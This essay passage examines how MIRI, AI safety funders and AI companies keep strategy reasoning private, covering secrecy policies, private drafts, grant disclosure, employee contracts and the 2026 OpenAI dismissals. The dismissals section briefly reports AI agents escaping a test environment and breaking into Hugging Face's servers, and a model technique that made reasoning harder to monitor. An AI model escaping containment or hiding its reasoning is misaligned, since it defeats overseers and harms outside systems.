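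One of the grants that MIRI (2020) announced that spring was $300,000 smaller than it had expected, but MIRI said that together the grants put it in an unexpectedly good position to grow. By December it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy therefore gave about 69 per cent of the total, compared with about 27 per cent of the $5.1 million that MIRI raised in 2018. The comparison exaggerates the change, since MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser in 2020, partly because it already had so much support. But the figures show that an institute with secret research could raise plenty of money if a few large funders trusted it.

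### What former staff described

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is more critical. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops and worked closely with MIRI.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account covers the period before Soares announced the policy. She wrote that many colleagues had secret projects she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because a refusal to answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

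If that is right, secrecy shielded the work from internal critics as well as external ones. Some readers thought it absurd to stop people who all understood the danger from talking to each other. Others replied that armies and intelligence agencies limit each person to what they need to know, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. That comparison is weaker for basic research, where nobody knows in advance whose knowledge will help with a problem.

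Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that an honest public conversation about the subject would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few points. His main example was a plan for using AI to prevent a catastrophe, which he had offered as his best concrete idea, without much confidence that it would work. He didn't say whether he disputed her description of the secrecy.

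Much of the argument that followed was about mental health. Taylor had connected the atmosphere around MIRI with serious mental health problems, including her own. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out important information about their causes, and she answered the criticism in *Occupational Infohazards* that December. This disagreement doesn't settle whether the secrecy rules were good for research. Her account of the rules is one person's recollection, but it is detailed, and Soares accepted that it was sincere.

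### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI kept its policy in 2021, after giving up on the 2017 programme that the policy was partly meant to protect. It was no longer short of money, since large cryptocurrency gifts had left it with about five years of spending in reserve. Most of its engineers had left, and the remaining researchers were trying other things. Their experiments of 2020 and 2021 were separate from the 2017 programme, so later complaints about private work at MIRI don't necessarily apply to that programme. One former researcher, for example, still thought that some work should be secret but felt somewhat burned out by years of private research in general.

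By then MIRI had been quiet for so long that a commenter under Soares's reply cited its silence as evidence that it wasn't an advocacy group. It soon became one, publicly challenging AI companies in 2022 to explain their safety plans. Its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), described a new strategy with several new teams. MIRI's main work was now to warn the public and policymakers about advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the governance team published Barnett and Scher's research agenda.

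In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone and that its strengths lay elsewhere. MIRI changed course mainly because it had lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, so the reversal doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake. But it made much of MIRI's strategic reasoning public. Critics who think that governments can't halt AI development, or that MIRI overstates the danger, can now respond to a book and a long research agenda.

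The years of private work still make MIRI difficult to assess. In the discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, someone replying on behalf of MIRI (2025) said that its past offered little help in judging its future projects, because it planned to try new things. The writer called the book a partial exception, since it showed that MIRI could succeed at something unfamiliar.

### Whether secrecy caused the failure

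Whether outside scrutiny could have helped depends on which of MIRI's three possible explanations for the failure is right. If the staff carried out the work badly, an experienced outside engineer might have noticed, and if the theory was wrong, an outside mathematician might have found the flaw. But if the problem was too hard, critics could at best have persuaded MIRI to stop earlier. Since Soares didn't know which explanation was right, nobody can say with confidence that openness would have saved the project.

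There are also reasons to doubt that it would have. The project was a long shot from the start, and researchers working in the open haven't found a replacement for gradient descent either. Soares wrote in 2018 that people who had read MIRI's papers often deeply misunderstood why it had written them, so useful criticism might have been rare. Even good criticism might not have changed much, because MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most research that was popular elsewhere. In the formula for a single decision to publish, q (the chance that outside review corrects a mistake) may have been low.

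Outsiders did respond to some of MIRI's work. MIRI was happy with the response to one paper it published in 2019, on how a trained AI might develop goals of its own, and said that the wider field had produced new research that engaged with it. The paper may have been unusually easy to discuss, since MIRI chose what to release, but the response shows that some outsiders were able to engage with MIRI's ideas.

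The evidence that secrecy delayed the discovery of the failure is somewhat better. MIRI didn't hide the warning signs, since outsiders heard every year that progress was slow, but they couldn't examine the work and decide for themselves whether "steady progress" was a fair description. That judgement was left to the people who had invented the ideas and staked their careers on them, and Soares's prediction of exciting results was wrong within about a year. An outsider with access might have been more sceptical in 2019. We can't know how much time this would have saved, and three years is not long for an ambitious research programme, even a public one. MIRI also deserves credit for announcing the failure plainly when vague optimism would have been easier.

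But the announcement described the failed research only in general terms. Another group looking for an alternative to gradient descent can learn that MIRI tried and gave up, but not which ideas it tested or where they failed, so the student who worried about duplicating MIRI's successes could just as easily repeat its mistakes.

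## Private drafts and unpublished reasoning at research groups and funders

MIRI had a written secrecy policy, but a lot of AI strategy work stays private without one. An author sends a link to a few people and never gets round to posting the text. In 2019 Wei Dai, who had also called for more public discussion of strategy, asked on LessWrong why people were so willing to comment on private drafts. Authors had invited Dai to read AI safety drafts in Google Docs, which often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for AI safety research. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who rarely wrote in public.

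The figure is one reader's impression, though nobody who replied disputed it. Dai worried that much of this effort was wasted. Authors left out arguments they disagreed with or had no room for, so the public never saw those arguments.

### How a draft circulates

A member of the team that runs LessWrong described the usual process in reply. Someone writes down a plan and shows it to one or two people, mainly to find out whether it makes sense at all. The writer then invites more readers, sometimes all together and sometimes in groups that are good at criticising different parts. They comment on particular sentences, suggest new wording and answer one another while the writer revises. The writer also looks for people willing to carry out each part of the plan, so by the end some of the critics may have promised to help. This is a good way to get a plan started, but people who have agreed to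 work on it are no longer independent judges of it.

Outsiders rarely see what the comments contain. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is an exception, publishing questions from an October strategy summit along with comments from about five people. One question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years, which matters because Chen suspects that the main funders of AI safety have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another comment suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money would then be worth less to AI safety. A more polished memo might have given a single probability and dropped the doubt about whether a crash would matter, although that doubt could change a funder's plans more than a better estimate would.

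### The case for private drafts

One person who answered Dai defended the existing practice, arguing that authors usually know who is likely to improve their work and that asking everyone lowers the average quality of the criticism. In this view, sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their objections seriously, which authors don't owe to everyone who comments on a public post. Authors can also make embarrassing mistakes in private, before anyone can take a screenshot.

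Privacy also helps commenters, since someone who works for an AI company or a think tank can offer a half-formed thought without appearing to speak for their employer. Friends will also recognise a guess about what an AI might do, which strangers may mistake for a confident prediction. Another respondent said that polishing a comment for the public takes three to five times as long, which often removes the motivation to write it. If that is true for most people, the extra time alone could account for a three- to fivefold difference in the number of comments, leaving only a factor of two or three for everything else.

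The defender of private drafts welcomed fairly adversarial public debate once a draft had been refined and published, partly because a hand-picked group might all have missed the same objection. This is a convincing argument for drafting in private, but it depends on the author eventually publishing something detailed enough to criticise.

### What disappears

Dai said that many drafts came out much later or not at all, and reported finding a couple of important ones only after hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation. Neither had been made public yet.

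Objections also stay private when the draft is published. The defender pointed out that critics could adapt their private comments and post them. The LessWrong team member replied that in practice people don't, and that occasional reminders wouldn't change their incentives. A critic would have to rewrite the comment for strangers and might annoy an author who had shared the draft as a favour.

The defender's own main concern was for people who would make good critics but can't get into a circle of readers. Members could look for strangers who write well in public and invite them next time, but the reply was again that people generally don't. Newcomers therefore have to prove themselves in public discussions that many experienced people avoid.

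Dai, though not a newcomer, found private drafts more stressful than public posts because a dull or foolish comment might end the invitations, and with them access to arguments that might never appear elsewhere. One other person reported a milder form of the same anxiety, and the LessWrong team member said that Dai's account had significantly changed their view. Someone suggested hiding commenters' names from one another, which would help people who fear looking foolish to other readers, but not a critic who worries about offending the author. Such a critic has a reason to correct details and keep quiet about a mistaken premise.

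Dai thought that some private discussions rested on a doubtful premise. In a small sample of unpublished documents about AI governance, the writers all seemed to assume that developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive if they invested a reasonable amount in safety research. The main problem would then be to stop companies from cutting corners on safety. But technical researchers were discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough. If not, governments might have to slow or stop AI development. At least one reader had the same impression of people working on governance.

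Technical researchers also kept doubts private. Dai knew of someone who had left an AI safety organisation partly because its approach seemed unlikely to work. Another researcher had privately admitted having little idea how their research would eventually lead to safe AI but, as far as Dai knew, had never written this publicly. Each group could have used what the other kept private, and neither had an obvious reason to regard it as dangerous.

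### Why Open Philanthropy stopped explaining every grant

Funders also have private drafts, which they use to decide who gets money. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their reasoning confidential. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, and gradually came to sympathise with the foundations.

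By 2014 Open Philanthropy no longer found other funders' silence puzzling. A carelessly written page could damage its reputation, and writing about its own decisions meant writing about the organisations it supported, which might object. Some write-ups took weeks or months of negotiation. Another funder had admitted withholding its reasons because they didn't meet academic standards. None of these difficulties concerned dangerous information. Open Philanthropy still thought openness was worthwhile, partly because readers could pick any claim that looked wrong and follow the links to its basis.

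Two years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He used AI as an example of how much time such writing could take. Two posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropists had taken him more than 70 hours, plus help from many others. They still gave only a broad outline, because the full case drew on many long conversations with experts. Staff had also begun to write separate internal and public accounts of each grant, so the public version no longer helped them keep track of their thinking.

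Karnofsky also listed several risks. Opponents could use details of a grantee's plans to prepare against them, staff could face harassment, and people might dismiss the funder as alarmist about AI. Bostrom calls the first kind of risk an enemy hazard. The last concerns reputation, though Karnofsky argued that a bad reputation would also make it harder to hire people and get expert advice.

Open Philanthropy still promised to list nearly all its grants, explain its reasons for working in each area, publish annual reviews and write about important changes of mind. It would describe some grants in detail, especially representative or interesting ones. It would also share more with people it trusted to keep the information confidential, an arrangement much like an invitation-only draft.

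### What the public contributed

The following year, Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he had been surprised more by how small the benefits of openness were than by its costs. He had once believed that useful knowledge was so widely spread that a funder should broadcast its views and invite everyone to respond. After nearly a decade of doing this, he struggled to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisation's mind. Most of the valuable criticism came from a few well-informed people, who usually had a private relationship with the funder.

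This is significant evidence, since few funders had tried as hard to be open. But Karnofsky acknowledged that the funder's failure to learn from outsiders might be partly its own fault. He also said he had changed his mind partly because he was no longer an outsider who needed information, and so valued public discussion less.

Readers pointed out that if someone read the funder's public work, became an expert critic and then got in touch privately, Karnofsky would count their criticism as a benefit of private discussion, even though it would never have existed without the public writing. Karnofsky agreed this had happened in some cases. He thought it was a reason to publish enough to attract such people, but not to explain every decision or answer every objection. Still, he worried about how the next generation of critics would develop if all serious conversations happened in private.

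Vipul Naik, who keeps public lists of donations, objected that the result showed only what the funder's own approach had achieved. He also thought the funder's recent posts were too vague to argue with. Four that he considered vague averaged 4 comments, while four more specific ones from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell averaged about 16. Another reader replied that flawed or controversial posts attract comments too, so the numbers don't measure quality. Karnofsky said he had kept the posts general because they covered broad subjects, and that he wasn't trying to avoid criticism.

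Naik's complaint is most relevant to AI. Karnofsky explained in 2016 that the public made few helpful criticisms because the funder couldn't share its full case. So the lack of good criticism doesn't show that outsiders would have had little to add if they had seen more. When the *AI 2027* forecasters published their code, titotal, an uninvited critic, found serious problems in it. One case doesn't show how often this would happen, and Karnofsky might not have read a long technical critique anyway. He wrote that he judged long criticisms by their summaries and felt no obligation to read more than about five pages.

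Other readers pointed out that people besides the funder benefited. One said its reports had saved months of duplicated research. Another had received a foundation's private grant write-ups and found them extremely useful. When this reader asked to post them, the foundation refused, for many of the same reasons as Karnofsky.

### What Coefficient Giving publishes now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Speed makes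 sense if advanced AI is close, but it also means fewer colleagues have to examine each decision.

The public record of those decisions has become less detailed. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how staff wrote a page for almost every grant, including the reasons for it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, from 2012 until mid-2025 the funder produced pages briefly summarizing most grantees' work. It now lists the vast majority of its grants in databases, usually within a few months. Manifund's *Trace* gathers public records of AI safety grants in one place, which helps outsiders see where the money goes, but it can't include reasons that funders haven't published.

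Coefficient does publish its general strategy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe three aims: making AI's abilities and risks more visible, developing safeguards, and training people and building institutions to respond. They say the funder deliberately supports experts who disagree with it. It also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger adds that the funder has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports a range of approaches. A new team is working out what to do if advanced AI arrives within a few years.

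Outsiders can question in general terms whether spreading bets is wise, but they can't check how the funder weighs one bet against another, or which emergency projects the new team ranks highest and why. Berger says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and an actual funding plan, and he may rebuild a research team to help close it. Several of the staff who had worked longest on big-picture AI strategy left in 2025. Their successors' work could affect far more money than most published strategy papers do, even if no outsider ever reads it.

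### Why most of this needs no secrecy

The reasons authors and funders give for this privacy are mostly about time, comfort and reputation. The LessWrong team member mentioned information hazards, but thought that feeling safe among trusted readers mattered more for many drafts. The grantmaker EA Funds used to publish reports explaining its decisions. The announcement *EA Funds has a public grants database* calls these reports excellent but time-consuming. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* policy keeps "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations", so the practice isn't unique to AI. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, someone hoping to become a grantmaker guesses that AI funders would happily show their memos to a trainee and keep them offline mainly because they fear hostile journalists. That is an outsider's opinion, but it fits what Karnofsky wrote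 about bad-faith quotation.

Coefficient has good reason to leave some grants unpublished, because publicity could endanger people under hostile governments or help a grantee's political opponents. It calls these cases rare, and it can often handle them by leaving out a name or delaying an entry. Its internal memos on AI strategy may contain more hazardous information than its grant records, but that doesn't justify treating every memo as hazardous.

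If reasoning goes unpublished because publishing it takes too much work, authors could make it easier by asking commenters at the start for permission to publish their comments, with or without names. They could also add a page to the finished paper giving the best objections they rejected and why. The early drafts could stay private.

For a funder, explaining everything would be expensive but not impossible. Coefficient made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. At 35 hours each, which was Karnofsky's own average for his two AI posts, explaining 200 grants would take 7,000 hours, or about four people working full-time for a year. That is a small cost beside the $157 million it gave, but Coefficient says that staff time is the main thing holding it back. It could instead publish its internal write-ups for 20 grants picked at random, with sensitive details removed. If one grant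 in ten rested on a serious mistake, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Someone would still have to spot the mistake, but random selection would prevent the funder from choosing only the decisions it found easiest to defend. A funder that picked grants because they seemed representative or interesting could do this even without meaning to.

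Making every draft comment public would probably backfire. People who value the privacy of a Google Doc would make their objections by phone instead, and then even the author might have no record of them.

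## How AI companies keep their planning confidential

Someone at a small nonprofit who wants criticism of a strategy memo can usually email it to a friend, but an employee of a large AI company might be fired for doing the same. For example, an employee might write a memo arguing that the company should offer to pause its largest training runs if two named rivals do too. Even if the memo contains no code or weapon instructions, the employee's contract, the company's limits on who can read what, its publication review and its rules about outside contacts all restrict sharing it with an independent critic.

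### Contracts for staff and former staff

AI companies, like most technology companies, make employees promise to keep internal information confidential, mainly to protect trade secrets. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Business plans can qualify, so the pause memo might count as a trade secret if it gave launch dates or the size of a planned data centre. Even if its author removed those details, a confidentiality clause would usually cover the rest. Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who merely thinks the strategy is mistaken.

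OpenAI went further with departing employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked them to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, refused to sign, although he said his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. That summer, US senators asked whether OpenAI would also drop other terms that could punish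 critics, such as the power to bar them from the occasional sales where staff can cash in shares. OpenAI repeated in reply that it had never cancelled earned shares.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements protected its reputation. Its confidentiality clauses already covered trade secrets, so the promise not to criticize the company mainly restricted criticism that revealed none. A former employee who signed couldn't safely have called OpenAI's public strategy reckless, even using only published facts. Because the promise was itself secret, outsiders could also mistake former employees' silence for a lack of serious complaints.

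### Limits on who can read what

An AI company may share a memo only with the people working on a particular project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security against spies. During the development of one model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office.

Companies limit which files each employee can open mainly for security, and this works well for algorithms and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A thief who steals one employee's password gets less if that employee can open fewer files. But the same limits can keep a strategy memo from colleagues who would have spotted its mistakes. Jessica Taylor described a similar problem at MIRI. A company can restrict access to its weights without placing the same limits on a memo about pausing development.

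### Publication review

If the author wants to publish the memo, other people in the company have to approve it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did go on to publish less about its technical work. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The Charter's forecast had not mentioned competition.

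Google DeepMind had a strong tradition of publishing its research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made papers harder to release. Current and former researchers described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and said that authors had to convince several staff members that a paper should be released. The delay seems designed to protect trade secrets. But one researcher said the company wouldn't release papers that showed Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than a rival's. That restriction would protect the company's reputation. Another researcher said DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses and said it often publishes them after warning the company affected.

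A dispute at OpenAI involved research closer to AI strategy. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had become reluctant to publish economic research that made AI look bad, such as findings that it might destroy jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that the company should study hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was itself putting AI into the world. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research and that the work was rigorous.

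Kwon's point about a company's priorities is reasonable, but it gives outsiders a reason to discount whatever the team publishes. If a company releases nearly all of its favourable findings and only some of the unfavourable ones, the collection can mislead even if every paper is accurate. Suppose ten internal studies find that AI helps workers and ten find that it harms them. If the company publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, 75 per cent of what readers see will be favourable, instead of 50 per cent. They can't correct for this unless they know how many studies the company withheld.

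Publication limits also drive away some of the people who think most about strategy. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage cited these limits as one reason for leaving OpenAI, where he had advised on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that some limits were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too much for him. His criticism is more credible because he accepted the case for review and still found that it stopped him from writing about subjects he thought important.

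### Talking to outsiders without publishing

An author who can't publish might still ask a trusted outsider for comments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did something similar before the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

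In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the document covered the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to advanced AI, and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He hadn't thought this was secret, since OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for controlling very powerful AI. If his account is right, the disputed line was a planning assumption rather than a technical secret, and outsiders could have usefully criticised it.

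He gave another explanation for his dismissal. After a serious incident, he had sent the board a memo about poor security, and *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that he received an official warning for it. He said the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and neither side has published enough to show which account is right.

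### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The dispute began with an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

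After METR's report on the attack appeared in late August, OpenAI came under pressure both to be more open and to stop leaks. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, and concerns about a secret technique behind it. The technique reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to read. A 9 September letter to OpenAI, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), cited new reporting suggesting that the company might have limited the outside audit. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

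Meanwhile OpenAI was looking for the source of the article. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to the Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who wrote *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal also reported that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

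In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the decision to fire them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons.

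The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in their details, from each other's. Korbak said the company told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reasons a pretext.

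Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the messages appeared in her own inbox with no indication of whose they were. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

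The three also deny being the source for the article about Astra. They say the article harmed their work, since they wanted companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor. They had heard a rumour involving a memo meant for the board, but couldn't answer it because OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI disputed that it was punishing dissent. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader, whom OpenAI didn't name, strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

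Parts of both accounts could be true. Even if Korbak's job was to talk to METR, he could have broken a rule about which details to share or which app to use. And OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who annoyed it. Disappearing messages on a personal phone would worry any security team. But Korbak and colleagues say that nobody had investigated an incident like this before and that the company was writing its policies as the work went on. If so, OpenAI needs to show that the rules were clear when the three supposedly broke them.

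OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It is also unclear who spoke to The Information and whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. The disappearing messages may make some of this impossible to establish, even for OpenAI. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The case is mostly about technical information and the investigation of an incident, but part of Balesni's work was strategy. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which requires talking to competitors and outside experts. Korbak and colleagues say he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. An employee with a memo about a joint pause would need to have similar conversations.

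Whoever is right, vague rules are likely to make the remaining staff more cautious. Suppose a researcher has 50 conversations a year with outside safety groups, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a violation to someone who reviews it later. The chance of at least one apparent violation in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

With only five conversations, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, so a sensible person might give up nine-tenths of the outside advice. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if the company was right to dismiss the three, because a researcher who knows that METR is an approved contact but Signal is not an approved channel can follow the rules without avoiding METR.

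### The challenge to publish plans

AI companies do publish some of their plans. In August 2022 OpenAI described its approach to alignment, which was to train AI with human feedback, then use AI to help people judge other AI, and eventually have AI do much of the alignment research. That December, Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI praised OpenAI for saying what its plan was, although Yudkowsky disagreed with it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, and said a company could leave sensitive parts vague and include different branches for things it was uncertain about.

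Bensinger and Yudkowsky argued that writing a plan forces a company to state its main assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions. They said a written plan also helps the company see which parts to change when it learns something new. Yudkowsky suspected that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, even a secret one. He and Bensinger also asked readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before reading MIRI's, so that MIRI's opinions wouldn't influence them.

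One reader objected that MIRI should have asked the companies before suggesting in public that they had no plan. The reader expected that both companies had done plenty of strategic thinking but might not have agreed on a view or written it down. Bensinger offered to publicise any correction and said people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. He also argued that when many colleagues polish a document, they tend to replace people's actual reasons with more respectable ones. That is a problem for the challenge too, because a company's lawyers and press officers would probably polish its plan before outsiders saw it.

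Someone else asked what MIRI's own plan was, and Bensinger admitted that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment. He thought it was fairer to demand a plan from companies that were trying to build advanced AI, which MIRI was not doing. This is a good answer, because a company that builds the technology is already acting on some view of how things will go, even if nobody has written it down.

In March 2023 Anthropic published its core views on AI safety, which considered how its work should change depending on whether alignment proved easy, hard or close to impossible. The company also said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. That month, two members of DeepMind's alignment team described their team's strategy. Google published a long safety plan in 2025, and Anthropic has repeatedly revised its scaling policy in public.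 Companies have therefore met much of the challenge, though it is hard to tell whether they published these documents because of it.

Most of these documents describe research and safeguards. Outsiders learn less from them about matters such as what a company would accept in a treaty, or how its leaders weigh a commercial deadline against a warning from the safety team. Even a clear-sounding promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It announced a new team at the same time, and many people assumed that the computing power was for that team. In 2024 OpenAI told senators that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the whole company. The original wording did allow for work by other teams, but readers couldn't check either version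 without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had and where it went.

### Which reasons for silence cover strategy

AI companies have good reason to withhold training methods and product schedules from competitors, and to keep secret how they secure their model weights. But neither competition nor security justifies withholding much of the pause memo. Its central claims are about how rivals and governments would behave, and the author could usually make them without revealing the company's launch plans.

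Bargaining is a better reason for confidentiality. If a company tells the public that it would accept strict regulation but prefers a mild version, lawmakers have little reason to offer the mild one. So the company can reasonably hide the worst deal it would accept. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an offer to pause if others pause, because rivals can't accept an offer they haven't heard. It also doesn't justify hiding the company's estimate of how dangerous its technology is, because the public needs that estimate to decide whether the company should be bargaining at all.

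A company's lawyers would have other objections to publishing its strategy. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, so a company might worry that even a public proposal for a joint pause would look like an invitation to collude. A frank estimate of the chance of catastrophe could also help someone who sued the company later. These concerns apply to high-level strategy more directly than trade secrecy does. The competition problem is a reason to involve a government in the proposal, and officials would then need to see at least some of the reasoning. A company's fear of lawsuits is a weak reason for the public to accept its silence.

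Companies may also fear that people will treat a published plan as a promise, as happened with Anthropic's old commitment to pause. If critics accuse them of bad faith every time they change their minds, companies will publish vaguer plans or none. They could reduce the problem by separating promises from current intentions and putting a date on each, though some critics would ignore the distinction.

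Finally, staff need room to disagree. An employee might not write that the chief executive's favourite plan is foolish if a journalist could soon read it. Like the argument for private drafts at nonprofits, this justifies keeping the discussion confidential but not the final decision, which senior staff could explain without quoting anyone.

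## How much strategy reasoning outsiders never see

AI companies, funders and research groups all keep some of their strategy work private, but nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how much. Even people in the field have had little idea. One person who called for more strategy research in 2019 hoped to learn how much was already being done in private, and how much was only talk and unstated shared assumptions.

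Estimating the share of strategy reasoning that outsiders never see requires knowing the total, and outsiders can count only the strategy papers a company has published. An insider who could also count the unpublished ones would still have to choose a unit, since a forty-page memo and a two-line message rejecting it are each one document. Reasoning in conversation is even harder to count, because a single conversation may cover several arguments, some of them repeated from earlier ones.

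Counting documents also doesn't measure their importance. Suppose a company writes 100 memos in a year and publishes all but the five in which it decides whether it would ever slow down. Outsiders have missed most of what they wanted to know, even though only 5 per cent of the memos are hidden.

That leaves indirect evidence, which comes from interviews and surveys of experts and from attempts to grade companies on what they disclose.

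### Asking the experts

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer thought the literature alone couldn't answer these questions, because many ideas were "not written down anywhere" and existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices.

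The interviews were prompted by the idea that much strategy reasoning goes unpublished, but they didn't measure how much. The write-up doesn't separate views that people had already published from views they hadn't. It reports that the experts disagreed with standard views more than the interviewer had expected, and that the field seemed more divided than an outsider might infer. For example, seven people broadly accepted the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. If the interviewer is right, published work misleads outsiders about how much experts agree.

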